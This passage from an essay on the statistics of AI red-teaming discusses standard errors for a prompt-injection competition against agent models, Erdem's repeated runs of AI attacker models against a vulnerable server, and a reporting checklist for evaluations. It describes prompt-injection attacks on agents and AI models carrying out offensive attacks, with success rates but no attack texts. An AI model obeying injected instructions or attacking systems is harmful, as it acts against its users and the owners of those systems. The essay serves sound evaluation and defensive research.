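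These attempts are not independent, so a binomial standard error is not appropriate. For a rate of 8.5% and an average of about 20,900 attempts per model, it would be only 0.19 percentage points. A small number of skilled participants contributed a disproportionate share of the successes. People saw each reply before writing their next attack, and they could reuse an approach that had worked on another model. They also chose which scenarios to attack and when to give up. Attempts by the same person tend to succeed or fail together, as do attempts that share a method or a scenario.

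A few people can have a large effect on the overall success rate. Suppose 100 beginners make 100 attempts each and succeed 2% of the time, while five experts make 1,000 attempts each and succeed 20% of the time. The overall success rate is 1,200 out of 15,000, or 8%, with a binomial standard error of 0.22 percentage points. Without one of the experts, the rate would be 7.1%, a drop of about four standard errors.

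In the real competition, most models faced between 130 and 160 people, who averaged around 144 attempts each. If everyone made the same number of attempts and the intraclass correlation between one person's attempts were only 0.05, the standard error for 8.5% would rise from 0.19 to about 0.55 percentage points. Unequal numbers of attempts would raise it further. A proper interval would come from repeatedly resampling people and scenarios from the data, keeping each person's attempts together.

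Even if the standard errors were ten times the binomial ones, the rates of the best and worst models, 0.5% and 8.5%, would be about four standard errors apart, so the difference between them would still be clear. The order of models whose rates are within a point of each other is not reliable.

Some features of the competition make the comparison fairer. Participants saw the models under random names, so they could not single out a model with a reputation for weakness, and the default choice of model was effectively random. But the organisers turned off extended reasoning for most of the models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and left it on for three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. That setting could account for part of the difference between those two models' results.

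The number of successes for each model rose almost linearly with the number of attempts, which suggests that participants had not run out of weaknesses they could exploit. This doesn't show that the attempts were independent, because the total could rise steadily even while some people improved, others left and everyone moved to new scenarios.

The competition and Erdem's study of four AI attackers illustrate two very different designs.

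| | Prompt-injection competition | Erdem's attack study |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 464 people | 4 models |
| Targets | 13 models | 1 server with three weak services |
| Scenarios | 41 | 1 |
| Attackers' instructions | Same goal in each scenario, free choice of method | One fixed prompt |
| Repeats | As many as each person chose, exact duplicates removed | 100 runs per model |
| Judge | Programs, a language model or both | Fixed rules |

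The competition covers many more attack methods, but Erdem's study gives a far clearer estimate of how the same attacker performs when it is rerun. Because the competition's main dataset excludes exact duplicates, it can't show how often one text would succeed if a participant sent it to the same model repeatedly.

The competition's rates also don't estimate how often agents are successfully attacked in ordinary use. Participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while real attackers would often have to find this out first. But participants had to succeed in a single message to the agent, and some real attackers can adapt over several turns. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, which seems too strong because a more skilled group could have done better under the same rules.

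The organisers later built a benchmark of 2,679 attacks by sampling up to nine successful ones for each combination of model and scenario. A success rate on this benchmark estimates a different quantity, because every attack in it has already worked at least once against some model, and none was written for the model that a later tester will examine. The rate could therefore be far higher or lower than new attackers would achieve.

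### How many runs studies use

Repeated runs are rare in published work on AI attackers. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* cites a survey of offensive-security evaluations that found studies typically use 1 to 10 runs per model. In one earlier study of attacks on Linux systems, the researchers ran each of four models once per test case.

A single run shows only that the observed outcome is possible. If an attacker succeeds in five of ten runs, the 95% interval for its success rate is 24% to 76%, so it might usually fail or usually succeed. With 50 successes in 100 runs, the interval narrows to between 40% and 60%.

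Erdem chose 100 runs because of cost and the time available, about 60 hours in total, and calculated the precision afterwards. Many testers will have to work this way, which does no harm if they report the interval and avoid verdicts it can't support.

Readers also cannot compare run counts without knowing what each run repeated. Ten runs with the same instructions do not cover the differences in instructions that Feffer and colleagues found among 228 exercises.

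### When every completed run succeeds

When an attacker succeeds in every completed run, the strength of that result depends on the number of runs. For n independent runs, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is 0.05 to the power 1/n, which mirrors the upper bound when every run fails.

| Completed runs, all successful | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
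| 10 | 74% |
| 58 | 95% |
| 100 | 97% |

All 58 of Claude Sonnet 4's undisturbed runs in Erdem's study succeeded, so the lower bound on its success rate is 95%. This bound applies only to that attacker, prompt, server and test software.

The word "completed" also needs care, because Erdem's totals leave out some failed runs. They include the 39 Claude runs that provider errors cut short. But when a run failed so badly that the software could not identify any stage of the attack, the software deleted it and tried again, up to three times. Complete outages therefore disappeared from the data, while partial ones counted as failed attacks. This probably made little difference to the conclusions, but deleting outages raises the success rate and counting them as failures lowers it.

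Counting only completed runs can also inflate the success rate when failures take longer than successes. Suppose that, without outages, half of an attacker's runs would succeed after 10 calls to its model and the other half would fail after 25. If each call has a 2% chance of hitting an outage that ends the run, about 82% of the runs that would have succeeded will finish, compared with 60% of those that would have failed. The success rate among completed runs will then be about 58% instead of 50%.

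### The case for publishing less

Developers have reasonable grounds for not publishing everything. Repeating tests takes money and time, and external testers may be short of both before a release. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after receiving access to GPT-6.2 Astra, and the configuration changed during that period. Running ten more seeds might have required leaving out a whole category of tests.

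Publishing details of attacks can also help attackers. Dziemian and colleagues released their test environment but kept most of the successful attack texts private. They published 95 that had worked against an open-weight Qwen model but had not transferred to any closed model. Developers received the attacks on their own models, so they can study those attacks and repair the models. The British and American government institutes received the full dataset.

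Success rates also don't matter when the purpose is discovery, because one confirmed success is enough. SecureBio's finding about the early variant was useful because OpenAI could act on it before release. Knowing precisely how rarely that variant refused would have added little to the decision to fix it. A developer who waits for a narrow confidence interval may delay the repair.

These arguments justify withholding attack texts and skipping some repeats, but they are much less convincing as reasons to omit the number of scenarios, seeds and failed runs. Developers can publish these counts with almost no effort once the tests are over, and the counts would rarely help an attacker. Even if the tests were meant to discover failures, readers need the counts when the same document uses the results to claim that one model is safer than another. A developer who ran each scenario once can say so,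 and readers can then treat a small improvement with caution.

If the results are sensitive, the tester can publish counts for each scenario, identified only by number. Readers could still calculate how much the counts vary between scenarios and whether an improvement came from many scenarios or from two or three, without learning what the scenarios contained.

### A reporting checklist

| Item to report | What a reader can work out from it |
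|---|---|
| Target version, settings, safeguards and test dates | Whether the result applies to the released system and whether two results describe the same one |
| Attacker version, tools, attempt limit and memory between attempts | Whether attempts are independent and whether two attackers had similar resources |
| Successes and attempts for each scenario | Variation between scenarios, an interval for similar scenarios, and a paired comparison with another target |
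| Success rate for each attacker seed and phrasing, and whether scenarios shared them | The error due to seeds and phrasings, and the benefit of adding more |
| Results of repeated runs with the same settings | Run-to-run variation and the chance that one run would miss a weakness |
| Rule for counting a success | Whether the figure is a rate per attempt or the chance of at least one success in k attempts |
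| Judge version, cut-off score and error rates against human labels for each target | A corrected success rate and its standard error |
| Method for the interval and the facets it treats as random | Which changes in a repeat evaluation the interval allows for |
| Runs started, completed, excluded and repeated, with reasons | Lower and upper limits on the success rate when some results are missing |
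| Limit and decision rule chosen before testing | The chance of wrongly passing or failing a target at a given true rate |
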